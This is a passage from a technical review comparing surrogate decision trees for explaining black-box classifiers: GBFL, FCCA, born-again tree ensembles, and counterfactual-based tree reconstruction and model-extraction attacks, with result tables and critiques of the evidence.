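| Black box | 96.1 | 99.68 | 85.8 | 69.4 | 83 | 88.98 |

GBFL has the highest local consistency on five of the six datasets, beating the best alternative by 28 points on WDBC and 15 on Sky Survey. Its trees are at most two points less accurate than the standard ones, and equally accurate on WDBC, but their clauses are longer.

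Even the best of these scores reflects a lot of disagreement. GBFL's tree contradicts the black box about the input, its PP or its PN in half the cases on WDBC and in 93% of them on Credit Card.

The published results also shifted the case for GBFL from accuracy to consistency. In the earlier version of the paper, Pedapati and colleagues compared only accuracy, which the clauses improved in six of eight comparisons. They suggested using a GBFL model's accuracy to judge the quality of a set of local explanations. But five of the six improvements were for logistic regression, which cannot combine features by itself and so has more to gain from ready-made combinations. The sixth was for a decision tree, whose accuracy on a Higgs boson dataset rose from 63% to 68%. In the published experiments, which used only trees, GBFL never beat standard training on accuracy.

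### How strong the evidence is on each dataset

The Credit Card result is much weaker than it looks in the table. GBFL's 7.03% is above distillation's 4.52%, but both figures seem to come from very few inputs. Ten of the twelve scores for this dataset (four each for local consistency, PPs and PNs) match a whole number of inputs out of 199, written as a percentage and cut off after two decimals. Any one score would match by chance only about 2% of the time. If 199 is right, GBFL's tree was consistent on 14 inputs, distillation's on 9, the standard tree on 7 and augmentation's on 4. A quarter of the dataset's 30,000 rows would have been 7,500 inputs. Finding each contrast point takes thousands of queries, which may be why so few inputs were used.

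On Magic, augmentation scores slightly higher than GBFL (57.24% against 56.76%). All the consistency scores for Magic are multiples of 0.04 percentage points, which is consistent with five splits of 500 inputs each. The gap would then be 12 inputs out of 2,500, so the two methods are best treated as tied.

The scores on Magic and Diabetes are harder to interpret because MACEM found no PNs for either dataset. Pedapati and colleagues therefore dropped the PN test and counted an input if the surrogate agreed with the black box on both the input and its PP. Under this rule, a constant classifier no longer scores zero. If the black box puts 65% of the inputs in one class, a tree with no splits that always predicts that class scores 65%. With two classes, the better constant classifier scores at least 50%. The published scores are 54% to 57% on Magic and 59% to 69% on Diabetes. Without the constant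 classifier's score for comparison, it is hard to tell whether any of the trees learned something about the black box's local behaviour.

The partial scores for the other four datasets show where GBFL's advantage lies:

| PP score, PN score (%) | Sky Survey | Credit Card | Waveform | WDBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.67, 44.01 | 61.80, 49.74 | 82.33, 59.69 | 88.78, 29.01 |
| Distillation | 78.57, 38.22 | 66.43, 23.11 | 72.72, 29.15 | 79.99, 33.03 |
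| Augmentation | 75.17, 12.16 | 57.28, 51.75 | 80.39, 62.77 | 91.99, 19.02 |
| GBFL | 79.44, 58.88 | 56.23, 74.87 | 84.66, 65.18 | 89.67, 61.01 |

GBFL has the highest PN score on all four datasets, which Pedapati and colleagues say confirms that it is strongest at agreeing with PNs. Its PP score is the highest on only three of the six datasets and the lowest on Credit Card, although they describe its PP scores as better than the others in most cases.

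PN scores can mislead because a constant classifier can score well. Sky Survey and Waveform have three classes, so the class that the black box predicts least often covers at most a third of the inputs. A classifier that always predicted that class would have a PN score of at least 66.7%, which no tree reached on either dataset. The better evidence for GBFL is that it has both high PN scores and the highest local consistency, which a tree can't improve by disagreeing with the black box about the input's class. GBFL clearly has both on WDBC and Sky Survey.

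Distillation also has unexpectedly low accuracy on two datasets. On Waveform, its tree reaches 61.2%, compared with 75.92% for the standard tree, although it learned from a black box with 85.8% accuracy. On Credit Card it reaches 48.6%, which is worse than always guessing the more common label. Distillation can lose some accuracy, but in the chip-factory experiment with ProfWeight it improved the tree slightly. Its low consistency on Waveform and Credit Card may therefore be due to poor training of the distilled tree. The standard tree is a safer comparison on these datasets, and GBFL still beats it by 7 points on Waveform and 3.5 on Credit Card.

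The height limit of five probably didn't reduce the other methods' accuracy, since all their trees ended up shorter than that. But if cross-validation chose the heights by accuracy, it would have stopped once extra splits no longer improved accuracy, and a deeper tree might still have been more consistent. A fairer comparison would also include ordinary trees with about as many total thresholds as GBFL's.

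### The missing fidelity figures

Reviewer 2 also asked for each tree's ordinary fidelity. The researchers promised to add it and said the test accuracies gave some indication of it. The published table does not include it, but the other scores limit what it could have been.

Write $f$ for fidelity, $c$ for local consistency, and $s_P$ and $s_N$ for the PP and PN scores, all as fractions. At least $s_P+s_N-1$ of the inputs must pass both the PP and the PN test. Only $c$ of the inputs pass these two tests and are also classified as the black box classifies them. The rest of those that pass both, at least $s_P+s_N-1-c$, must be inputs on which the surrogate disagrees with the black box. Therefore

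$$f\le 1-(s_P+s_N-1-c)=c+2-s_P-s_N.$$

For GBFL on Credit Card, this gives $0.0703+2-0.5623-0.7487\approx 0.76$. It gives about 0.70 on Waveform and 0.99 on WDBC. On Sky Survey the result is above 1, so the bound is uninformative.

The derivation assumes that each partial score tests a single condition and that all the scores come from the same inputs. The results on Magic support the first assumption for the PP score. Local consistency on Magic requires the surrogate to be right about both the input and the PP. GBFL scores 56.76% on local consistency and 61.68% on the PP score, but the two figures would be equal if the PP score also required the surrogate to be right about the input. There is no similar check for the PN score.

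On Credit Card, the bound means that in at least 24% of cases, GBFL's tree passes both contrast tests but misclassifies the input. In these cases the tree switches class between the PP and the PN, but it puts the input on the wrong side of the switch.

The accuracies also limit how often the surrogate and the black box can agree. If the surrogate is right on a share $a_T$ of the test inputs and the black box on a share $a_B$, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least $a_T+a_B-1$. They disagree on at least $|a_B-a_T|$. The table combines both kinds of limit, assuming that the researchers measured accuracy and consistency on the same inputs. This is doubtful for Credit Card, where the accuracies do not fit 199 inputs.

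| | Standard: local consistency | Standard: possible fidelity | GBFL: local consistency | GBFL: possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Survey | 31.1% | 98.9% to 99.5% | 48.8% | 97.4% to 98.0% |
| Credit Card | 3.5% | 30% to 91% | 7.0% | 29% to 76% |
| Waveform | 12.5% | 62% to 71% | 19.6% | 61% to 70% |
| WDBC | 18.8% | 89% to 97% | 50.1% | 89% to 97% |

Sky Survey is the best real example of the problem that GBFL addresses. The standard tree must match the black box on nearly 99% of inputs, but it agrees with the black box on all three of the input, its PP and its PN in only 31% of cases. GBFL's tree has lower fidelity but much higher local consistency, so choosing a surrogate by fidelity alone would mean choosing the tree that contradicts more of the local explanations.

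On Waveform, GBFL's tree disagrees with the black box on at least 30% of the inputs themselves, so many of its failures have nothing to do with contrast points. A tree of this size may be too small to imitate that network.

### Is the comparison circular?

Reviewer 1 found the experimental comparison convincing, but Reviewer 3 called it circular because GBFL builds its features from PPs and PNs and the metric then measures agreement with PPs and PNs.

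Pedapati and colleagues replied that the metric doesn't depend on how someone obtains a consistent model, and that anyone who wants one is free to use all the available information. They also pointed out that augmentation uses the contrast points even more directly and does worse, which is a good answer to the suspicion that any method with access to the points would do better. On the four datasets with PNs, augmentation's local consistency is between 2% and 7%, below even the standard tree's. And if the scored inputs were held out of training, as test inputs normally are, GBFL wasn't trained on their particular contrast points.

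But the reply does not address biases that MACEM has on every input. In the earlier example with a base salary of 65 thousand, MACEM gives a rejected applicant who earns 50 thousand a PN of 80 and a PP just under 60, although 60 is enough for approval. A surrogate that approved only from 75 would pass all three tests for this applicant. A generator that can move in any direction would put the counterfactual just above 60, where the surrogate would wrongly reject the applicant. Because GBFL takes its thresholds from MACEM's points, it could learn misplaced boundaries like this one and still be scored as consistent.

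Scoring the same four trees with a different counterfactual generator would show whether GBFL's clauses captured something about the black box's boundary or mainly MACEM's way of searching. GBFL would keep most of its lead in the first case and lose it in the second. One would compute new counterfactuals for the test inputs with DiCE or the method of Wachter and colleagues, then check each tree on the input and its counterfactual. The PP test would be dropped because these generators don't produce PPs. Some of GBFL's 28-point lead on WDBC could well survive, but its lead of five inputs on Credit Card is too small to interpret either way.

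Nobody seems to have published this test for GBFL. The closest evidence comes from *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, which trained neural-network surrogates for a model of the HELOC credit data, using counterfactuals from six different generators. With 100 queries, one training method reached 92% to 95% fidelity on test data with five of the generators but only 80% with the sixth, so the choice of generator can affect what a surrogate learns. However, these surrogates were not trees, and the comparison used fidelity, so it doesn't show whether a surrogate trained on one generator's points agrees with another generator's points.

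### Which class should a pertinent negative get?

Reviewer 3 also questioned the PN test, which requires the surrogate to give the PN a different class from the one the black box gives the input. The reviewer argued that two consistent models should give the PN the same class. The researchers answered that a PN is by definition in a different class from the input, so the equation is correct.

The difference arises only with three or more classes, because with two there is only one other class. On Sky Survey, the black box may classify an object as a star and its PN as a quasar. A surrogate that classifies the PN as a galaxy passes the test, even though it disagrees with the black box about the PN. The reply explains what a PN is but not why this should count as agreement.

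One can defend the looser test because the explanation is meant to show what would make the object stop being a star, and the surrogate also predicts a class other than star. The distinction matters more for a loan applicant. If a lender's classes are "approve", "reject" and "refer to a human", and the lender's letter says a change would lead to approval, a surrogate that predicts a referral is not consistent with the letter. Two of the four datasets with PNs have three classes, so GBFL's scores of 48.84% on Sky Survey and 19.55% on Waveform are upper limits on what a stricter test would give. The other trees' scores on these datasets are also upper limits, and a stricter test could change how the trees rank.

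### One contrast point out of many

Reviewers 3 and 4 objected that the metric uses only one PP and one PN per input, although other points may do almost as well. Reviewer 4 asked which PN is closer if one lowers an applicant's age by 5 years and the other lowers the applicant's income by $3,000.

The researchers replied that contrastive methods return one PP and at most one PN, that users normally put features on a common scale beforehand, and that the choice between candidates is left to the generator. Reviewer 4 called this "half an answer" because the choice of scale remains a free parameter, and suggested testing how the results change with several PPs or PNs per input.

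Such a test would need a rule for combining the points. Suppose each input had 19 counterfactuals, the median that Ignatiev and colleagues found for XGBoost models. A surrogate that agreed with each one 95% of the time, independently, would agree with all of them for only 38% of inputs. Requiring agreement on every point would therefore give almost any small tree a low score. Averaging over the points would be less strict, and would make the score depend less on which counterfactual the search found.

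## Trees whose split points come from counterfactuals, 2020 to 2025

GBFL's clauses can bound a dozen features at once, which makes its trees hard to read. A counterfactual can also provide the threshold for a much simpler split on a single feature. For example, if a decision flips when an applicant's salary passes 60 thousand, a tree can split on whether the salary is above 60 thousand. Some researchers have used such thresholds to build small trees that approximate a black box. Others have built trees that match it on every possible input, but these can be very large.

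### Reading a threshold off a counterfactual

Piccialli, Romero Morales and Salvatore (2022), in *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis*, propose FCCA, short for the title's "feature compression based on counterfactual analysis". It is designed mainly for tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost. FCCA scales every feature to run from 0 to 1. For an input $x$, it then looks for the counterfactual $x'$ that minimises

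$$\lambda_0\|x-x'\|_0+\lambda_1\|x-x'\|_1+\lambda_2\|x-x'\|_2^2.$$

The first term counts the changed features, and the other two penalise the size of the changes. With the recommended weights of 0.1, 1 and 0, changing one more feature adds the same penalty as moving a feature by a tenth of its range.

The constraints describe the ensemble. For each tree, a set of yes-or-no variables records which leaf the counterfactual $x'$ lands in, and exactly one of them must be "yes". If the path to that leaf requires feature $j$ to lie above a threshold $c$, then $x'_j\ge c+\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is a small tolerance; if it requires the feature to lie below $c$, then $x'_j\le c-\varepsilon_j$. The combined predictions of the chosen leaves must give the other class. Users can add constraints, for example to keep age fixed. A standard solver finds the counterfactual that requires the smallest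 change and proves that no smaller one exists.

The tolerance is the smallest gap between neighbouring values of the feature in the training data. For each feature that changed by more than the tolerance, FCCA takes one small step back from the counterfactual towards the input:

$$t_j=x'_j+\varepsilon_j\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j-x'_j).$$

Suppose the input's value is 0.30, the counterfactual's is 0.52 and the tolerance is 0.01. The sign is negative because the input lies below the counterfactual, so the threshold is $0.52-0.01=0.51$.

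For a tree ensemble, this step back recovers one of the ensemble's thresholds. The solver moves a feature no further than it has to, so a feature that must cross a threshold at 0.51 stops at 0.52, the first value the tolerance allows. Subtracting the tolerance gives 0.51 again. FCCA therefore chooses among thresholds already in the ensemble.

This works only if the counterfactual is the nearest possible one. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) tested DiCE on random forests of 100 trees and found that its counterfactuals were, on average, up to 4.8 times as far from the input as the nearest possible ones. If DiCE had moved the feature to 0.72, FCCA would have placed the threshold at 0.71 and put every value from 0.51 to 0.71 on the wrong side.

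Even the closest counterfactual may not be unique. For one benign breast tumour in the same study, two exact methods found different ways to reach a "malignant" prediction at the same total distance of 8. One changed five features, and the other changed four but moved one of them further. FCCA's penalty for each changed feature would break this tie in favour of the four-feature counterfactual, but other ties would remain.

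FCCA also loses the connection between changes in the same counterfactual. If a counterfactual lowers the debt and raises the salary, FCCA records two unrelated thresholds, whereas GBFL's clauses keep conditions on several features together. Each threshold also depends on the applicant's other features, so it may not apply to other applicants. With the lender that approves anyone whose salary is more than 2.2 times their debt, Ana owes 30 thousand and her decision flips at a salary of 66 thousand, while Ben owes 34 thousand and his flips at about 75 thousand.

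Piccialli and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced the ensemble with a linear support vector machine, whose boundary is a single flat surface that can be slanted. On one dataset, the thresholds spread over almost the whole range of each feature, so the counterfactuals mainly showed which features mattered and gave little guidance on where to split them.

### From thresholds to a small tree

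FCCA computes counterfactuals for many training rows and counts how often each threshold appears. It then drops every threshold whose count is below the $Q$-th quantile of all the counts, where $Q$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. If five thresholds appear 1, 2, 4, 20 and 50 times, $Q=0.7$ keeps only the last two, while $Q=0$ keeps all five. Changing $Q$ does not require computing new counterfactuals.

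Each remaining threshold becomes a column in a table of zeros and ones. For row $i$ and a threshold $t$ on feature $j$, the entry is 0 if $x_{ij}\le t$ and 1 otherwise. Features without thresholds have no columns in the table.

With $Q=0$, the table avoids a fault of GBFL's grid, which can put an input and its pertinent negative in the same interval on every feature. In the worked example, the input at 0.30 gets a 0 in the column for 0.51 and its counterfactual at 0.52 gets a 1. Every input from which FCCA took a threshold likewise differs from its counterfactual in at least one column, so some tree can always tell the two points apart. A higher $Q$ no longer guarantees this for people whose counterfactuals cross unusual thresholds. If a lender demands a higher salary from a small group of self-employed applicants, that threshold may be among the first removed. But if the tree can use only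 a few thresholds, it is reasonable to prefer the ones that the most counterfactuals cross.

The table is also small enough for an exact tree-learning algorithm. CART chooses one split at a time and never reconsiders it. GOSDT, which Piccialli and colleagues use alongside CART, searches for the tree $t$ with the lowest value of

$$\text{err}(t)+\lambda H_t,$$

where $\text{err}(t)$ is the share of training rows that the tree gets wrong and $H_t$ is its number of leaves. They set $\lambda$ to 10 divided by the number of training rows, so an extra leaf has to correct more than ten mistakes to be worth adding. They also limit trees to a depth of three, which allows at most seven splits and eight leaves.

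### Thresholds guessed from a reference ensemble

GOSDT needs yes-or-no columns, so a numerical feature becomes one column for each possible split between neighbouring values. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* that the 23 features of the HELOC credit data become 1,917 columns, and nine features of a Dutch dataset on reoffending become 53,890.

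Their solution is to take thresholds directly from a boosted tree ensemble, without any counterfactuals:

1. They train the ensemble and list every threshold in its trees.
2. They rank the thresholds by how much each one helps to separate the classes, and remove the least important.
3. They train the ensemble again on the remaining thresholds.
4. They repeat this until the ensemble's performance on the training data drops.

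The optimal tree on the reduced table cannot be much less accurate on the training data than the original ensemble. Let $t^*$ be that tree, $T$ the original ensemble, and $t'$ any single tree that makes the same predictions as the reduced ensemble on the training rows. Then

$$\text{err}(t^*)-\text{err}(T)\le\lambda\,(H_{t'}-H_{t^*}).$$

The proof starts from the fact that $t^*$ has the lowest possible total of errors and leaf penalties, so its total is no higher than that of $t'$. The tree $t'$ makes as many errors as the reduced ensemble, which performs no worse than the original because the removals stop before performance drops. If $\lambda=0.001$, $t'$ has 20 leaves and $t^*$ has 8, then the error of $t^*$ is at most 1.2 percentage points higher than the original ensemble's.

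Like all the guarantees in the paper, this one concerns the true labels, so the tree may make its errors on different people than the ensemble does. The guarantee also assumes that the tree can grow as deep as it needs to, which a limit of three tests does not allow.

McTavish and colleagues gave GOSDT and another exact algorithm 30 minutes and 125 gigabytes of memory to find trees of depth five on seven datasets. With all possible thresholds, every run exceeded one of the two limits. The guessed thresholds cut training times by orders of magnitude and hardly changed accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, a further shortcut based on the ensemble's errors helped GOSDT find a tree in half a second with a depth limit of three. The tree had seven leaves and was 68.9% accurate on test data. Raising the limit to five gave nine leaves and 69.6% accuracy, but took 35 seconds.

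### FCCA's results

Piccialli and colleagues tested FCCA on six datasets, with a boosted ensemble of 100 one-split trees as the black box. For the three largest datasets, they trained on 5,000 rows and kept the rest for testing.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Black-box accuracy | Seconds to run FCCA once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | 14 | 82.8% | 7.7 |
| Arrhythmia | 453 | 191 | 79.4% | 21.5 |
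| Ionosphere | 351 | 32 | 91.5% | 8.2 |
| Magic | 19,020 | 10 | 83.1% | 23.8 |
| Particle | 86,209 | 50 | 88.9% | 16.8 |
| Vehicle | 98,928 | 100 | 85.4% | 25.2 |

With $Q=0$, GOSDT trees built from FCCA's thresholds were about as accurate as those built from guessed thresholds on all six datasets. Maps of the two sets of thresholds also looked very similar. This is unsurprising, since both methods chose from the thresholds in 100 one-split trees, which contain at most 100 different ones. According to Piccialli and colleagues, the advantage of computing counterfactuals is that users can tune the number of features through $\lambda_0$ and the number of thresholds through $Q$. They can also restrict the counterfactuals, for instance to plausible rows.

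Raising $Q$ makes the table simpler but loses information, and FCCA comes with two measures of this trade-off. The compression rate is one minus the number of distinct rows in the new table divided by the number of training rows. The inconsistency rate covers rows that have become identical but have different labels:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}\min\{n_l^0,\;n_l^1\},$$

where $n_l^0$ and $n_l^1$ are the numbers of training rows of each class that share the pattern $l$. Suppose 100 applicants collapse into two patterns, one with 40 good payers and 10 bad ones, the other with 5 good and 45 bad. The compression rate is 98%, and the inconsistency rate is $(10+5)/100=15\%$. No model trained on this table can be more than 85% accurate on those applicants, because it has to treat everyone with the same pattern alike.

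On five of the datasets, raising $Q$ to 0.7 removed many thresholds and kept accuracy high. The exception was Magic, where the inconsistency rate rose to almost 20%, so no tree could classify much more than 80% of the training rows correctly. Accuracy on the test data also fell.

### Accuracy without fidelity

Piccialli and colleagues describe the tree as a surrogate that resembles the black box, but they report only its accuracy, not its fidelity. They also do not test whether the tree agrees with the counterfactuals that supplied its thresholds.

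Similar accuracy would not show that the tree agrees with the black box. On Ionosphere, a tree that equalled the black box's accuracy of 91.5% could agree with it on as few as 83% of inputs. Agreement is also doubtful because the published algorithm keeps the true labels in the table instead of the black box's predictions, so the tree is not trained to copy the black box's mistakes.

FCCA also skips every training row that the black box misclassifies. If a lender's model wrongly rejects a good customer, her counterfactual contributes no threshold, even though she may have the most reason to compare the two explanations. On the three largest datasets, FCCA used only correctly classified rows to which the black box gave a probability between 50% and 70%. This saves time because counterfactuals take longer to find for inputs far from the boundary.

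If one computed the inconsistency rate $\delta$ by counting the black box's classes within each pattern instead of the true labels, $1-\delta$ would be the highest fidelity that any model built on the table could reach on the training rows. One could calculate this limit before training a tree.

### Rebuilding a forest as one tree

Exact agreement is possible if the black box is made of trees. A tree ensemble divides the input space into rectangular regions and assigns one class to each, and a single tree with enough splits can do the same. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) looks for the smallest tree that makes the same prediction as a given forest on every possible input. Breiman and Shang coined the term "born-again trees" in 1996 for trees that only approximate an ensemble.

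The method starts by listing all the forest's thresholds, which divide the feature space into cells. Two thresholds on salary and one on debt give $3\times2=6$ cells, while ten thresholds on each of ten features give about 26 billion. The forest's prediction is constant within a cell, so the new tree needs no other thresholds.

The algorithm then considers regions, which are boxes made of neighbouring cells. If $\Phi(R)$ is the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a region $R$, then

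$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if every cell in }R\text{ has the same class,}\\ \min\limits_{\text{splits}}\bigl\{1+\max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\bigr\}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm stores the answer for each region because different sequences of splits often lead to the same region. It also uses bounds to skip splits that cannot improve the result. The problem is still NP-hard, and so is just checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere.

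Vidal and colleagues tested the method on random forests of only ten trees, each at most three tests deep. They first grouped every continuous feature into ten ranges, which limited the number of thresholds. The table shows the average number of leaves.

| Dataset | All trees in the forest | Exact tree with the least depth | Exact tree with the fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
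| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| HELOC | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Pima Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

The exact tree for HTRU2 is small enough to read, but for Breast Cancer, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves has nearly 15 times as many leaves as the whole forest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) also warns that such a tree can grow too large to interpret.

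Many of the splits only reproduce the forest's behaviour in regions with no data, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore prune any split that has no training rows on one side. This reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while average test accuracy went from 80.4% to 80.3%.

However, the guarantee no longer holds after pruning. Every training row stays in the same leaf, so fidelity on those rows remains 100%, but the tree may now be wrong in regions without data. Counterfactuals can easily fall in those regions, as they did in the loan example, which had no applicants between 60 and 63 thousand.

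### Rebuilding a model from its counterfactuals

The born-again method needs access to the forest's thresholds. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, achieve the same exact agreement using only answers to queries. They aim to show a security risk, since a company that supplies counterfactuals to its customers could be letting them copy its model. An auditor who wants an exact surrogate can use the same procedure.

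Their Tree Reconstruction Attack works on a queue of boxes, which at first holds one box covering the entire input space:

1. It takes a box from the queue and asks for the black box's class at the centre.
2. It asks for a counterfactual to the centre that lies within the same box.
3. If there is one, it splits the box at the counterfactual's value for every feature that changed, and adds the new boxes to the queue.
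4. If there is none, it turns the box into a leaf with the class of the centre.
5. It stops when the queue is empty.

The counterfactual only has to be locally optimal, meaning any small shift would either move the point out of the new class or bring it no closer to the centre. This ensures that each changed value lies on a real boundary of the model.

Khouna and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two features that each run from 0 to 1. The first query is at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature changed, so the algorithm splits the square at $x_2=0.4$. It then queries the centre of the upper part, (0.5, 0.7), and finds a boundary at $x_1=0.7$. After three rounds, it has reproduced part of the model's boundary, and the unexplored boxes are still in the queue.

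The loan example takes three rounds. Suppose salaries range from 0 to 100 thousand. A salary of 50 thousand, the centre of the range, is rejected, and its counterfactual is 60 thousand, so the algorithm splits there. It then finds no counterfactual from the centre of either part, which leaves a tree with a single split at exactly 60 thousand. The surrogate trained on predictions for the applicants split at 63 thousand.

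The finished tree has perfect fidelity because a box becomes a leaf only after the search has established that it contains no input of any other class. The tree therefore agrees with the black box on every possible input, including all PPs, PNs and other counterfactuals, whichever generator produced them. Its local consistency is thus 100%, and none of the surrogates in the GBFL experiments came close to this.

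The guarantee holds only if the search never misses a counterfactual. With MACEM, which found no PNs on two datasets, the algorithm could stop after one round and return a tree that assigns every input the same class. In *Counterfactual Maps*, DiCE also failed to find a valid counterfactual for up to 17% of inputs, although one always existed. Exact solvers meet the requirement, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several families of them on ten datasets. But these solvers need access to the ensemble's internal structure, so an outside auditor would need the owner to run one and answer the queries.

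The black box's decision boundaries must also run parallel to the axes, as a tree's do. For the lender that compares salary with 2.2 times the debt, the algorithm would keep adding smaller and smaller splits along the slanted boundary and never finish. It therefore cannot handle the neural networks in the GBFL experiments.

### How many queries it takes

Let $s_i$ be the number of different thresholds that the model has on feature $i$. In the worst case, the algorithm has to examine every cell of a chessboard, and the number of queries grows in proportion to

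$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1),$$

where $m$ is the number of features. With three thresholds on each of two features, this product is 16. With three on each of ten features, it is about one million.

Khouna and colleagues also compare the algorithm with an ideal attacker who already knows the model and only has to confirm it. If there are $n$ thresholds in total, the most favourable trees take this attacker $2n+1$ queries. The sum in their proof simplifies to $2\prod(s_i+1)-1$ queries for the algorithm in its worst case, so the ratio between the two can be as large as

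$$\frac{2\prod_{i}(s_i+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

This is $7/5$ with one threshold on each of two features, and more than 34,000 with three thresholds on each of ten features. They prove that no method that keeps dividing boxes this way has a better worst case, even if it queries points other than the centre.

Real models were much easier to recover. The experiments used five datasets, including Adult Income and German Credit, and decision trees with depth limits from four to ten or no limit. The algorithm recovered every tree exactly. It usually needed far fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact attack that requires the black box to reveal which leaf each input reaches. This advantage was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features.

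They tested random forests only on COMPAS:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Copying a forest with thousands of nodes took fewer than 150 queries because many of its trees repeat each other. Two rival attacks train a surrogate on counterfactuals. After 3,000 queries, their surrogates agreed with these forests on 98% to 100% of inputs, but the attacks could not certify the result. However, COMPAS is an unusually easy case. The version in these experiments has five features, three of them yes-or-no, so there are few boxes to find.

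### How large an exact tree gets

Even in the easy case, the tree is too big to take in at a glance. Each query either splits a box or creates a leaf, and each split produces at least two new boxes, so more than half of the queries create leaves. The copy of the 100-tree COMPAS forest therefore has at least 65 leaves, whereas FCCA's trees have at most eight.

In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna and colleagues divided random forests of 100 trees, each up to five tests deep, into exact sets of boxes and built a search index over them. The index had about 280 nodes for COMPAS, 4,800 for HELOC, 1.6 million for Seeds (a dataset with only 210 rows) and 4.5 million for Pima Diabetes. Index nodes are not the same as leaves, and the researchers used a fast method that does not minimise the number of boxes. Even so, a tree would have to be thousands of times smaller than the Seeds or Pima Diabetes index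 before anyone could read it.

The exact solver is also slow. It took an average of 43 seconds per counterfactual for the Pima forests. At that speed, a million queries would take more than a year, although searches within small boxes may be quicker.

Such a structure can still speed up computation. After building the index for the Pima forests, which took about eight minutes, Khouna and colleagues could compute 1,000 optimal counterfactuals in 32 seconds instead of 12 hours. A lender could use such an index to write its letters, even if nobody could understand the lending policy from it.

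An exact tree can also help people who need to follow only one decision. Vidal and colleagues' exact trees for Breast Cancer had over 2,000 leaves when built to minimize depth, but their longest path had only 12 or 13 tests on average, each with one threshold. A path in GBFL's tree for Sky Survey, which is not exact, can involve 22 conditions. An auditor who checks individual rejections may therefore be better off with a large exact tree if the black box is a forest of modest size, but a loan officer who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general needs a tree of FCCA's size.

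The reconstruction algorithm offers a compromise because it can be stopped early. After splitting a box, it gives one part the class of the box's centre and the other the class of the counterfactual, so it always has a usable tree. In the experiments, these unfinished trees had higher fidelity than the rival attacks' surrogates after the same number of queries. But the algorithm explores boxes in the order it finds them and does not search for the few splits that would matter most in a small tree.

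GOSDT looks for the best small tree, so FCCA could get closer to GBFL's aim by using the black box's predictions as labels in its table and adding the counterfactuals as extra rows. GOSDT would then choose its seven splits to reduce total disagreement with the black box across the inputs and the counterfactuals. An eight-leaf tree would still contradict some counterfactuals for most black boxes, but the number of contradictions would be part of what GOSDT minimises.

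## Training a surrogate on the contrast points themselves, 2020 to 2026

A contrast point is a row of feature values that the black box has already classified, so one can add it to the surrogate's training data, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. The surrogate keeps the original features, and its tests can stay as short as "salary above 60 thousand". Neural networks trained this way can copy a black box closely. In the 2020 experiments, though, trees trained this way had the lowest local consistency on four of the six datasets.

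Pedapati and colleagues took the idea from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who had shown in 2019 that counterfactuals written by people could improve a classifier. For example, a person might change "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie" and label the new sentence negative. A surrogate must instead be trained on the black box's label, even where no person would agree with it.

### Counterfactuals as ordinary training rows

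Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals to copy black boxes that were small neural networks. They sent each black box up to 1,000 rows and received a class and a DiCE counterfactual for each row. They then trained a neural network on the rows and the counterfactuals, treating both alike. For comparison, they trained a surrogate on the black box's classes alone, always using a larger pool of rows. The table shows fidelity for surrogates with the same architecture as the black box.

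| Dataset | 100 rows with counterfactuals | 1,000 rows with counterfactuals | Classes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 89.0% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 rows) |
| COMPAS | 87.1% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 rows) |
| Default Credit | 97.1% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 rows) |

The results in the last column are suspiciously weak. The surrogate trained on classes alone predicted the true labels with 76.1% accuracy on Adult Income and 77.9% on Default Credit. Always guessing the more common class would be right about 76% and 78% of the time, so these surrogates probably gave nearly everyone the same class. State and colleagues' three-test tree, trained on predictions alone, reached 92.1% fidelity on Adult Income, although it imitated a different black box.

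Each counterfactual has the opposite class to its input, so half of the training data falls in each class. Part of the gain may come from this balance. Aïvodji and colleagues mention the balance as an advantage of their method, but one can also balance classes without counterfactuals.

The comparison also counts each counterfactual as a single query, which is fair if the lender already provides counterfactuals. An auditor who has to search for them with MACEM needs at least 5,000 queries for each, and could use the queries needed for 1,000 counterfactuals to label five million rows instead.

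The choice of starting rows also affected fidelity. With 1,000 synthetic rows on Adult Income, fidelity was about 93% when each feature followed its real distribution, but 84% to 86% when the rows were spread evenly over the input space.

### Boundary shift

In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta analyse a drawback of treating a counterfactual like any other training row. Learning algorithms tend to keep their decision boundary away from the training points, because such a boundary usually works better on new data. But a counterfactual lies right beside the black box's boundary, so a surrogate that leaves room around it puts its own boundary in the wrong place.

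The lender approves anyone earning 60 thousand or more. Suppose the best-paid rejected applicant in the training data earns 52 thousand and the worst-paid approved one earns 70 thousand. The learning algorithm puts its boundary halfway between the closest points of opposite classes.

| Training data (salaries in thousands) | Highest rejected | Lowest approved | Surrogate's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
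| Applicants only | 52 | 70 | 61 |
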